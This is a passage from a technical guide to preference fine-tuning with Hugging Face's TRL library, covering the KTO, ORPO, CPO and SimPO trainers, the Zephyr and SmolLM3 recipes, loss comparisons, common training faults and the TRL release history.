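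`ld_alpha` corrects for length more mildly than `sigmoid_norm`. In the longer completion, it multiplies the log-probability of each token beyond the shorter one's length by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives standard DPO, and 0 leaves those tokens out. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests starting at 0.5. In the example, the last five tokens of the rejected completion would then count half. If that completion's log-ratio is spread evenly across its tokens, it changes from −5 to −4.5, and the loss rises from 0.403 to 0.420. Most of the sum is unchanged, so β keeps roughly its usual scale.

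`sync_ref_model` moves the reference model towards the policy during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* reports gains of up to 19% over DPO on dialogue and summarization data, as judged by GPT-4. Each update makes the policy and reference more alike, so log-ratios shrink and a `sigmoid` loss tends to jump back towards 0.693. After the first update, the logged rewards no longer measure drift from the original model. The default interval is 512 steps, so a shorter run never updates the reference.

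## KTO, ORPO and CPO trainers, and the Zephyr recipes

Every `loss_type` in `DPOTrainer` takes preference pairs, and all of them except `sft` compare the policy with a reference model. TRL has separate trainers for users who don't have preference pairs or can't use a reference model.

| Trainer | Data | Reference model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `KTOTrainer` | single answers labelled good or bad | yes | stable |
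| `BCOTrainer` | single answers labelled good or bad | yes | experimental |
| `ORPOTrainer` | preference pairs | no | experimental |
| `CPOTrainer`, which includes SimPO | preference pairs | no | experimental |

When Hugging Face released version 1.0, KTO was only a candidate for the stable tier, but users now import it directly from `trl`. The other three are under `trl.experimental`, so their settings may change in any release.

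The choice of trainer usually depends on the data. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks has one rated answer per prompt and can't be turned into pairs afterwards, so it suits KTO. Saving memory is a weaker reason to switch, because an adapter or precomputed log-probabilities also remove the second model from a `DPOTrainer` run. ORPO and CPO help most when a run updates all the weights on a streaming dataset, where precomputing doesn't work.

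### KTO and BCO: one answer at a time

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each row has a prompt, a completion and a true-or-false label. With $r$ for the completion's log-ratio, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-v)\big],\qquad v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r-\mathrm{KL})\big)&\text{if the answer is good}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(\mathrm{KL}-r)\big)&\text{if it is bad.}\end{cases}$$

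KTO uses a KL term, which measures how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model, as its reference point. A good answer lowers the loss only to the extent that its log-ratio exceeds this term. Computing the term exactly would require sampling from the policy, so the trainer pairs each prompt with a completion that belongs to another prompt in the batch and uses the average log-ratio over these mismatched pairs as an estimate.

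The trainer requires a per-device batch larger than 1 because, with one example per device, the only completion available would be the prompt's own, and $r$ and KL would cancel. Hugging Face recommends a per-device batch of at least 4 and an effective batch of 16 to 128. Gradient accumulation can't fix a poor KL estimate, because each estimate uses only the examples in the current step. The trainer also reads the data in order, since it creates the mismatched pairs in advance, so a dataset sorted by label will produce batches with only one label unless users shuffle it first.

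At the first step, every log-ratio is zero and each answer has a loss of 0.5. For the example pair from the earlier sections, with log-ratios of 2 and −5, β = 0.1 and a KL estimate of 1, the losses are 0.475 and 0.354. With a KL of zero, they would be 0.450 and 0.378, which are the two terms of the `apo_zero` loss. `KTOTrainer` offers this zero-KL version as `apo_zero_unpaired`, which needs no KL estimate, so the batch rules don't apply to it. In both versions, the gradient is largest when an answer's log-ratio is at the reference point and shrinks as it moves away in either direction, so badly misjudged answers have little influence, as under `exo_pair`.

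The weight $w(y)$ corrects for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Hugging Face advises raising the weight of the rarer kind until the weighted ratio of good to bad is between 1:1 and 4:3. With 1,000 good and 4,000 bad answers, `desirable_weight` should be between 4 and 5.3. Some users have trained successfully on only one kind of answer, though Hugging Face suggests a conservative learning rate if all the answers are bad. For most models at the default β of 0.1, it advises against learning rates above 1e-6, and the rate should be lower if β is lower.

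`KTOTrainer` also accepts preference pairs and automatically splits them into separate examples, which discards the information that the two answers belong to the same prompt. The KTO paper's abstract reports results equal to or better than those of preference-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

`BCOTrainer` applies the two halves of the `bco_pair` loss to unpaired answers. It compares each answer's implicit reward with an average implicit reward, whereas KTO uses a KL estimate as the baseline. Its logistic loss keeps giving a large weight to badly misjudged answers.

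### ORPO and CPO: pairs without a reference model

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Let $p(y)$ be the completion's average probability per token, meaning the exponential of its mean log-probability. In the notation of Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, the loss is

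$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y^+)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y^+)}{1-p(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{1-p(y^-)}\right).$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers. In the example, the average log-probabilities are −2.4 and −2.6, so the SFT term is 2.4 and the preference term is 0.59 before weighting. With λ = 0.1 the total is 2.46, nearly all of it from SFT. Some codebases, including TRL in its `ORPOConfig`, call this weight `beta`. Raising it strengthens the preference term but doesn't keep the model close to a reference model.

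One-stage training is convenient, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, by one of ORPO's authors, reports that two Mistral models trained this way matched or beat Zephyr-7B, Tülu 2 13B and Llama 2 Chat 13B. Gorbatovski and colleagues later compared the methods more closely on Llama 3.1 8B, using one dataset throughout and tuning each method separately. One-stage ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. When they ran SFT first and then trained on the preference term alone, ORPO reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

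Their algebra suggests a reason. The preference term before weighting equals

$$-\log p(y^+)-\log\big(1-p(y^-)\big)+\log\big(p(y^+)(1-p(y^-))+p(y^-)(1-p(y^+))\big),$$

which already contains the SFT loss, so adding it again may be redundant. `ORPOTrainer` always adds it, and anyone who wants the stronger version has to change the loss.

CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which its authors developed for machine translation, takes the DPO loss, deletes the reference model and adds an SFT term:

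$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\alpha\log p(y^+).$$

The example pair has log-probabilities of −48 and −65, so its margin is 1.7 at β = 0.1. The margin in DPO is 0.7 because DPO subtracts the gap of 10 that existed before training. Longer answers have lower summed log-probabilities, so without that subtraction, a pair with a long rejected answer starts with a large positive margin, and one with a long chosen answer starts with a large negative margin.

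SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) avoids this by averaging over tokens. It also asks for a minimum margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y^+)-\beta\log p(y^-)-\gamma\big).$$

Users select SimPO in `CPOTrainer` with `loss_type="simpo"` and set `cpo_alpha` to 0 to remove the SFT term. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the example pair has 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 inside the sigmoid and a loss of 0.744. Without γ, the loss is the same as `sigmoid_norm` with a reference model that gives every token the same probability. The loss doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point, so users have to limit drift through the learning rate and the length of the run.

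### Zephyr-7B

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but others didn't find data and settings that worked until about that autumn, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6*. Zephyr-7B was among the first successes. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues built it at Hugging Face from Mistral 7B, using TRL and no human labels (*Zephyr*, 2023). A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

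The SFT data came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and opened answers to ordinary questions with "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, all rated by GPT-4. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always taking the worst would have made the pairs easier and less varied. The quick start in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still uses a version of this dataset.

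The final Zephyr model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, with β = 0.1. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. On the original AlpacaEval, Zephyr beat the baseline model in 90.6% of comparisons, compared with 92.7% for Llama 2 Chat. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in math and coding, and the team did not address safety.

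To see what each stage contributed, Tunstall and colleagues trained shorter variants:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Without SFT, the model did not properly learn the chat format and kept printing turn markers after its answers. More SFT on the best answers lowered both scores, so seeing better text does not alone explain the benefit of DPO. One epoch of DPO added only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score, although the paper describes the gain as large on both benchmarks.

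After one epoch of DPO, accuracy on the training pairs was almost perfect, a clear sign of overfitting. Yet benchmark scores didn't fall, and the best model had three epochs of DPO. A model with more than one epoch of SFT, however, got worse with longer DPO training. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, was more cautious in *RLHF progress*, noting that many people regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise. He also observed that more DPO on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on tests like AlpacaEval. GPT-4 both rated the training answers and judged the benchmarks, so these scores may partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4's preferences. The paper warns that GPT-4 is biased toward models distilled from it.

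### From the paper to the recipe file

Hugging Face published the training code in the alignment-handbook, a repository of scripts and YAML files. Each YAML file holds all the settings for one run. The current settings for Zephyr differ from those in the paper. According to *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, the data company Argilla found a few thousand wrong preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a bug in TRL's SFT trainer had ended training early. With both problems fixed, one epoch at β = 0.01 gave results comparable to the original three epochs at β = 0.1.

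The full settings in the middle column below come from the model card of *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, a one-epoch re-run, except for β, which comes from the handbook.

| Setting | Paper | Handbook recipe | `DPOTrainer` default |
|---|---|---|---|
| epochs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| peak learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-7 | 1e-6 |
| pairs per update | 32 | 128 | 8 per GPU |
| schedule | linear, 10% warm-up | cosine, 10% warm-up | linear, no warm-up |

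The trainer's defaults for β and epochs match the older settings, so a user who copies only the dataset from the recipe gets a different run from the recipe's.

On held-out pairs, the handbook's own model, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, had an accuracy of 75%, a loss of 0.504 and a reward margin of 1.0, which gives an idea of a normal result. The average implicit reward of the chosen answers was −1.05. At β = 0.01 this is a log-ratio of −105, so even the chosen answers had become far less likely than before training. A version trained with a 4-bit base model and an adapter, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, used a learning rate ten times higher and came close, with 74% accuracy and a margin of 0.66. The recipe transfers less well to a smaller model. In *Question*, eengad reports that Gemma 2B scored 4.22 on MT-Bench after SFT and 4.35 after DPO.

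The handbook still receives occasional changes but seems to be past its most active period. In May 2026, beam's *huggingface/alignment-handbook*, a profile on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last commit as a month old and classed the repository as "dying". The installation instructions in Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook* pin PyTorch to version 2.6.0 for reproducibility. The recipes are therefore most useful as records of settings that worked, and users with a current TRL release will probably need to adapt them.

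### Later recipes

In February 2024 the handbook added a recipe for Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. In Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), the team used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, then asked the model to critique and rewrite each reply. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. About 21,300 examples went to SFT and as many to DPO, mixed with UltraChat and UltraFeedback to keep the model helpful. One round of generation produced the data for both stages, and *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (2025) points out to readers with a single GPU that this reduces the work.

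The resulting model avoided harmful output on all ten test prompts, and on five of ten when a jailbreak prompt preceded them. A baseline trained without the constitutional data avoided it on five, and on one with the jailbreak prompt. But a model trained with SFT alone scored the same as the one trained with SFT and DPO, so this small test gives no evidence that the preference stage made the model safer. The model card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, also reports an average margin of 4.67, which is misleading because the loss of 0.633 and accuracy of 67% show that the model ranks some pairs wrongly by a large margin.

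A later experiment on LessWrong, *contextual constitutional ai*, adapted the method, using about 3,000 harmful prompts per stage and replacing PPO with DPO to avoid training a separate preference model. Its description labels the initial answers "preferred" and the revised ones "rejected", the reverse of Hugging Face's order. This is probably a mistake in the text, but the same mistake in a dataset would train the model to give the harmful answers.

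Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST AI used the handbook's ORPO recipe, from April 2024, to train Zephyr 141B from Mixtral 8x22B. ORPO needs no reference model, which saves a lot of memory at this size. At 16-bit precision, a reference copy of a model with 141 billion parameters would take 282 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). According to *SmolLM3* (2025), the pairs for ordinary answers came from the Tülu 3 preference data. For reasoning, the team generated new pairs, with answers from Qwen3-32B as chosen and answers from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. This needs no judge, but it assumes that the larger model's answer is always better, and the policy may learn to imitate that model's style as much as its reasoning. The `apo_zero`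 variant is meant for cases like this, where the chosen answers come from a much stronger model than the one being trained, but the post specifies neither the variant nor β.

Hugging Face reports that APO did better than DPO in internal tests and that scores rose in math, science, coding, chat and other areas, but it gives no figures for this stage alone. Performance on long documents fell. The team mainly blamed an earlier round of reasoning training, but also the APO data, which was limited to 24,000 tokens. To fix this, the team averaged several APO checkpoints and combined the result with an earlier checkpoint, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which restored the base model's long-context score. The released model scored 36.7% on the AIME 2025 math competition with reasoning and 9.3% without, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of APO, because both scores come from the final model.

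### Which loss does better?

Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. It had to repeat the IPO runs after finding that TRL summed log-probabilities where IPO needs an average. After the fix, IPO performed about as well as DPO, and both did better than KTO on paired data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a broader test, starting every loss from the same SFT model and searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They tested ORPO in its two-stage form, with an added β that scales the log-odds. The table gives the best win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, and for Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries.

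| Loss | What it compares | ArenaHard, 8B (%) | Summaries, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | the two answers | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | the two answers | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| IPO | the two answers | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| DPO | the two answers | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| APO-Zero | each answer separately | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| Cal-DPO | each answer separately | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| NCA | each answer separately | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| ASFT | each answer separately | 13.5 | 87.2 |
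| SFT only | – | 2.6 | 35.6 |

On the 8B model, all four losses that compare the two answers beat all four that score each answer separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the probability of this split occurring by chance is 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same split. On the summaries, almost every loss did equally well, and on the 3B model trained on UltraFeedback the differences were mixed. Within the better group, the confidence intervals of about two points overlap, so we can't conclude from the ArenaHard scores that SimPO is better than DPO.

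The paper's explanation is that a loss on separate answers also uses some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt up or down, which doesn't improve their order. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little for either kind of loss to do well. The team supports this explanation with controlled experiments, but it remains a hypothesis.

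The result suggests that using `nca_pair` or `apo_zero` to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely may reduce quality somewhat. It also conflicts with Hugging Face's experience with SmolLM3, where APO did better on different data. KTO also scores each answer separately, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test it. Neither comparison gives someone who already has pairs a reason to split them up for `KTOTrainer`.

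On the 8B model, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 also raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. The SFT stage needed only 5 to 10% of UltraChat, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues, for most losses to reach at least 95% of the score they had with the full set.

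## Mistakes that spoil a run, and what changed between releases

Most faults in a DPO run don't stop it. The loss falls, accuracy rises and the trainer saves a model, so the user has to look for the problem. When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0, it announced plans for trainers that print warnings about such problems, but its examples, which concern idle GPU memory and two reinforcement learning quantities, wouldn't catch the faults below. Setting `logging_first_step=True` helps because some of these faults show most clearly at the first step, which the default log averages with the next nine.

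### A growing margin and a less likely chosen answer

The reward margin can rise even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. A rising margin therefore does not always mean the model is improving, although Hugging Face told users it did in an older tutorial. Researchers call the drop in the chosen answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement." The lost probability moves to other answers, which can be worse than both.

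Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 50% of the time, "Never" 30% and "Yes" 15%, and a preference pair marks "No" as better than "Never". Training might change these probabilities to 30%, 1% and 60%. At β = 0.1, the margin would rise from 0 to 0.29 and the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.559, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced the effect to pairs whose two answers look alike inside the model. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and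 rejected answers, their score for a pair is

$$\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\lVert h^+\rVert^2.$$

Removing the pairs with the highest scores reduced the problem. TRL has no setting for this, so users have to compute the score themselves before training.

Displacement appears in the log as `rewards/chosen` falling below zero while `rewards/margins` keeps rising. This pattern doesn't prove harm, since the handbook's Zephyr model ended with an average log-ratio of −105 on chosen answers and was still a normal result. Users have to sample answers from a few checkpoints to find out where the probability went. If the samples are bad, they can remove pairs with near-identical answers, stop earlier, lower the learning rate or add an `sft` term.

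### Answers that grow longer or never end

Standard DPO can make a model verbose because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the log-ratios become 4 and 1. The margin grows only because the chosen answer is longer.

The trainer doesn't log the length of the model's answers because it generates no text. Before training, users can compare the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers. During training, a custom callback can generate answers to a fixed set of prompts and record their lengths. If length is the problem, `sigmoid_norm`, `ld_alpha` and selecting pairs of similar length all reduce its influence.

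Truncation can teach the model not to stop. With a prompt of 300 tokens, a chosen answer of 900 and a rejected one of 500, the default `max_length` of 1,024 leaves room for only 724 tokens of the chosen answer. This cuts off the chosen answer's end marker but keeps the rejected answer's. Training then makes the end marker less likely in the rejected answer and never makes it more likely in the chosen one. Raising `max_length` or filtering out pairs over the limit prevents this. If a higher limit takes too much memory, `padding_free=True` avoids computing on padding, but it requires FlashAttention 2 or 3.

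When training vision-language models, truncation may remove some of the image tokens and cause errors, so Hugging Face recommends `max_length=None` for these models.

When a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL pads with the end-of-text token, so a custom collator that masks every padding token also masks the end-of-text token that ends each answer. Custom collators must also truncate sequences before padding them, because the trainer doesn't truncate afterwards.

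A run can also go wrong at the boundary between prompt and answer. In Hugging Face's plain-text example, the prompt "The sky is" has no final space and the answer " blue." starts with one. Moving the space to the prompt can change the tokens on both sides of the boundary, so the model trains on a sequence it would rarely see in use. The problem won't show up in the reward metrics. Users can check for it in a minute by decoding only the tokens that the completion mask selects in one processed row and confirming that the text starts and ends where the answer does.

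### A loss that stays near 0.693

If the loss barely moves from its starting value, the policy still nearly matches the reference model. Truncation can also keep the loss near its starting value. If a prompt alone fills all 1,024 tokens, both answers are cut off entirely, so the margin is always zero and the pair has no effect on training. If a fifth of the pairs are like this, accuracy can't exceed 80% and the average loss can't fall below 0.139.

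When an adapter run barely learns, the usual cause is the learning rate. TRL defaults to 1e-6 and doesn't raise it for adapters, though about 1e-5 suits them better. At the default rate, the rewards stay within a few hundredths of zero, even if accuracy is above 50%. Using an adapter's rate for a full run makes the loss drop quickly toward zero and `logps/chosen` fall steeply.

When DPOTrainer loads a model by name, the weights are in float32 even with `bf16` on, which many users notice only when the GPU runs out of memory. Passing `model_init_kwargs={"dtype": torch.bfloat16}` halves the memory the weights use.

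Storing weights in 16 bits can stop a full fine-tuning run from learning. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. An AdamW step at a learning rate of 1e-6 changes a weight by roughly 0.000001, so rounding cancels the change. Only weights smaller than about 0.0005 would move. Some distributed-training frameworks, such as DeepSpeed, avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. For full runs without such a copy, float32 is safer, though it uses more memory. Adapters avoid the problem for the base model, whose weights are frozen. The default precision has also changed. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists a switch in late 2025 to the precision in which the model was saved, but the current documentation gives float32, so it is best to set the precision explicitly.

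The `grad_norm` metric helps distinguish these causes. If it is normal while the loss stays flat, the updates are too small or get rounded away. A value near zero suggests a problem with the data.

### The wrong reference model

The most common mismatch is a policy that has been through SFT and a reference model that has not. The first value of `rewards/chosen` is a more sensitive test for this than the first loss. Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 30 and that of the rejected one by 29. At β = 0.1, the first loss is 0.644, close to the 0.693 expected when the two models match, but `rewards/chosen` is 3.0 when it should be zero.

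This mismatch arises easily when the SFT stage also used an adapter, for example when someone loads the base model, adds the SFT adapter and passes only the base model as `ref_model`. Older TRL releases let users avoid it by loading the SFT adapter twice under different names and identifying the copies with `model_adapter_name` and `ref_adapter_name`. The current `DPOConfig` has neither setting. In any release, users can avoid the mismatch by merging the SFT adapter into the base weights, saving the result, and starting DPO from that model with a new adapter and no `ref_model`. An early 2024 release, whose notes are titled *DPO important fixes*, added an error for users who pass both a `ref_model` and a `peft_config`, which prevents some of these mistakes.

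Restarting an interrupted run can also change the reference. If users pass the last checkpoint as `model`, the trainer uses that half-trained policy as the new reference. The loss jumps back to 0.693, and the policy can drift as far from the new reference as it had already drifted from the old one. Users can avoid this by creating the trainer with the original model and calling `train(resume_from_checkpoint=True)`, which also restores the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

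### Settings copied from papers

Many entries in Hugging Face's paper index put the paper's whole batch size into `per_device_train_batch_size`, which sets the number of pairs on each GPU. The number that matters for the result is

$$\text{pairs per update}=\text{pairs per GPU}\times\text{GPUs}\times\text{accumulation steps}.$$

The entry for DPO sets 64 pairs per device, so on eight GPUs each update would use 512 pairs, eight times the paper's batch. The entry for SLiC sets 512, which becomes 4,096. Batches this large usually don't fit in memory, and a user who lowers the number until the run fits may end up with a batch far smaller than the paper's. Hugging Face's customization guide shows the correct method, which combines four pairs per device with eight accumulation steps for a batch of 32.

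The learning rate of 1e-2 for `ipo` comes from a toy problem in the IPO paper, where the policy has three parameters, one for each action it can choose. Language model weights are typically around 0.01 or 0.02, so at this rate AdamW would change most of them by about their own size in the first few steps and destroy the model. A rate between 5e-7 and 1e-6 is a more sensible start for a full run.

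Some entries also omit settings that the papers specify. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps. The index entry for DPO doesn't set the optimizer, warm-up or number of epochs, so the run defaults to AdamW, no warm-up and three epochs. The SLiC entry selects `hinge`, which is the later RSO version of the loss. The index is useful for finding which settings belong to a method, but the paper's main language-model experiment is a better source for their values.

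### Bugs that changed results

TRL's `ipo` loss had a summing error from its first release, in v0.7.5, until v0.7.11 corrected it in February 2024. Hugging Face had to repeat part of its comparison of losses because of the error. IPO results from the affected releases are weak evidence about the method, and a β tuned on them won't carry over to later versions.

A second bug affected mixture-of-experts models. `DPOTrainer` supported their load-balancing term, which keeps training from sending most tokens to the same few subnetworks ("experts"), but for a time the term had no effect because its coefficient was always zero. The current trainer sets this coefficient with `router_aux_loss_coef`, which defaults to 0.001. At that value the term changes the logged loss by only a few thousandths, so you can't tell from an old run's log whether it was active. Before continuing from a mixture-of-experts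 model trained with an old release, it's worth checking how evenly the model uses its experts.

*DPO important fixes* also lists a smaller correction to padding, and the TRL changelog published by Safety CLI, a Python vulnerability scanner, records a small fix for models whose tokenizer has no beginning-of-text token. Old results on such models are somewhat suspect, particularly if generated answers started or ended oddly.

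### Releases

`DPOTrainer` first appeared in TRL v0.5.0, about two months after the DPO paper. For the next two and a half years, any release could break existing scripts. Since version 1.0, the stable tier has followed semantic versioning, so incompatible changes can come only in a new major version. For example, TRL has deprecated two `DPOConfig` options, `pad_token` and the `keep_end` truncation mode, but will keep accepting them until version 2.0. In the experimental tier, which includes the ORPO, CPO and BCO trainers, any release can still break scripts. Even in the stable tier, a bug fix can change your results when your settings stay the same.

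The table lists the releases that matter most for preference training. piwheels' *trl* and von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026) give exact upload dates for some of them.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.0 | August 2023 | first `DPOTrainer` |
| 0.7.5 | December 2023 | IPO, KTO and cDPO losses |
| 0.7.11 | February 2024 | correction of `ipo` |
| 0.8.0 | March 2024 | `KTOTrainer` |
| 0.8.2 | April 2024 | `ORPOTrainer` and `CPOTrainer` |
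| 0.9.3 | June 2024 | `sppo_hard`, `robust` and `nca_pair` |
| 0.10.1 | August 2024 | `apo_zero` and `apo_down` |
| 0.12.0 | November 2024 | chat data, new preprocessing for DPO |
| 0.26.0 | December 2025 | KTO and CPO trainers become experimental |
| 0.29.0 | early 2026 | most structural changes for 1.0 |
| 1.0.0 | March 30, 2026 | stability promise |
| 1.4.0 | 2026 | `sigmoid_norm` |
| 1.11.0 or earlier | by August 2026 | `KTOTrainer` stable again |
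| 1.14 | by September 10, 2026 | adapter support in an asynchronous reinforcement learning trainer |

*Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) refers to TRL 1.14, so TRL had fourteen minor releases in the 164 days after 1.0. At that rate of about one every twelve days, newer ones have probably followed. Most don't affect `DPOTrainer`, but two colleagues who run an unpinned `pip install trl` in the same month can get different versions.

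According to Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1*, moving from 0.29 to 1.0 takes little work, but one change can alter the training data without raising an error. Some file formats fill in `None` for every key that a message lacks. Earlier trainers removed these values, but version 1.0 does not, so a chat template may treat an absent tool call as present. Users with older datasets can apply `remove_none_values` before training or resave the data with the `Json` type that `datasets` 4.7.0 introduced.

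### Options that no longer exist

Many tutorials and published scripts still use options that the current trainer lacks.

| Old option | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `loss_type="kto_pair"` | `KTOTrainer`, which splits pairs automatically |
| `loss_type="aot_pair"` | `loss_type="aot_unpaired"` |
| `rpo_alpha=x` | `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` with `loss_weights=[1.0, x]` |
| `reference_free=True` | `CPOTrainer` with `cpo_alpha=0` |
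| `max_prompt_length` | shorten or filter prompts before training |
| `tokenizer=` | `processing_class=` |

Despite its name, `aot_pair` was the version for unpaired data, so replacing it with `aot` would change the objective. The replacement for `reference_free` uses an experimental trainer, so pinning the TRL version is more important.

Removing `max_prompt_length` has the largest side effect. The option limited the prompt separately, which reserved space for the answer. Deleting it from a script clears the error, but a long prompt can now push the answer out of the sequence.

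An option can also keep its name but apply to fewer losses. In v0.7.5, combining `sigmoid` with `label_smoothing` gave the cDPO loss, which allows for wrong labels. The current documentation describes `label_smoothing` only for `robust` and `exo_pair`, so an old cDPO configuration may now run as plain DPO.

### What to record

Defaults change between releases, so the full `DPOConfig`, including every default value, should be saved next to the model. A list of the settings the user changed is not enough to repeat a run. The `trl env` command, added in v0.12, prints the hardware and the versions of TRL and related libraries. For an installation from source, the commit should also be recorded, because the version number doesn't identify the code.

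The configuration doesn't cover everything that affects the result. A complete record also includes:

- the exact revision of the starting model, and of the reference model and any adapter if they differ
- the tokenizer and the chat template
- the dataset revision, the code that filtered or reformatted it, and the number of pairs that exceeded `max_length`
- the precision of the weights
- the number of GPUs, from which others can work out the pairs per update
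- the training log from the first step, and a held-out set of pairs with its results
- a fixed set of prompts with the answers before and after training

The seed defaults to 42, so two runs with default settings share it. They can still differ slightly, because some GPU operations don't return exactly the same result each time. Setting `full_determinism=True` removes most of this variation but slows training. Repeating the run with two or three seeds and reporting the spread is usually more informative, and also shows whether a difference between two losses is larger than chance.
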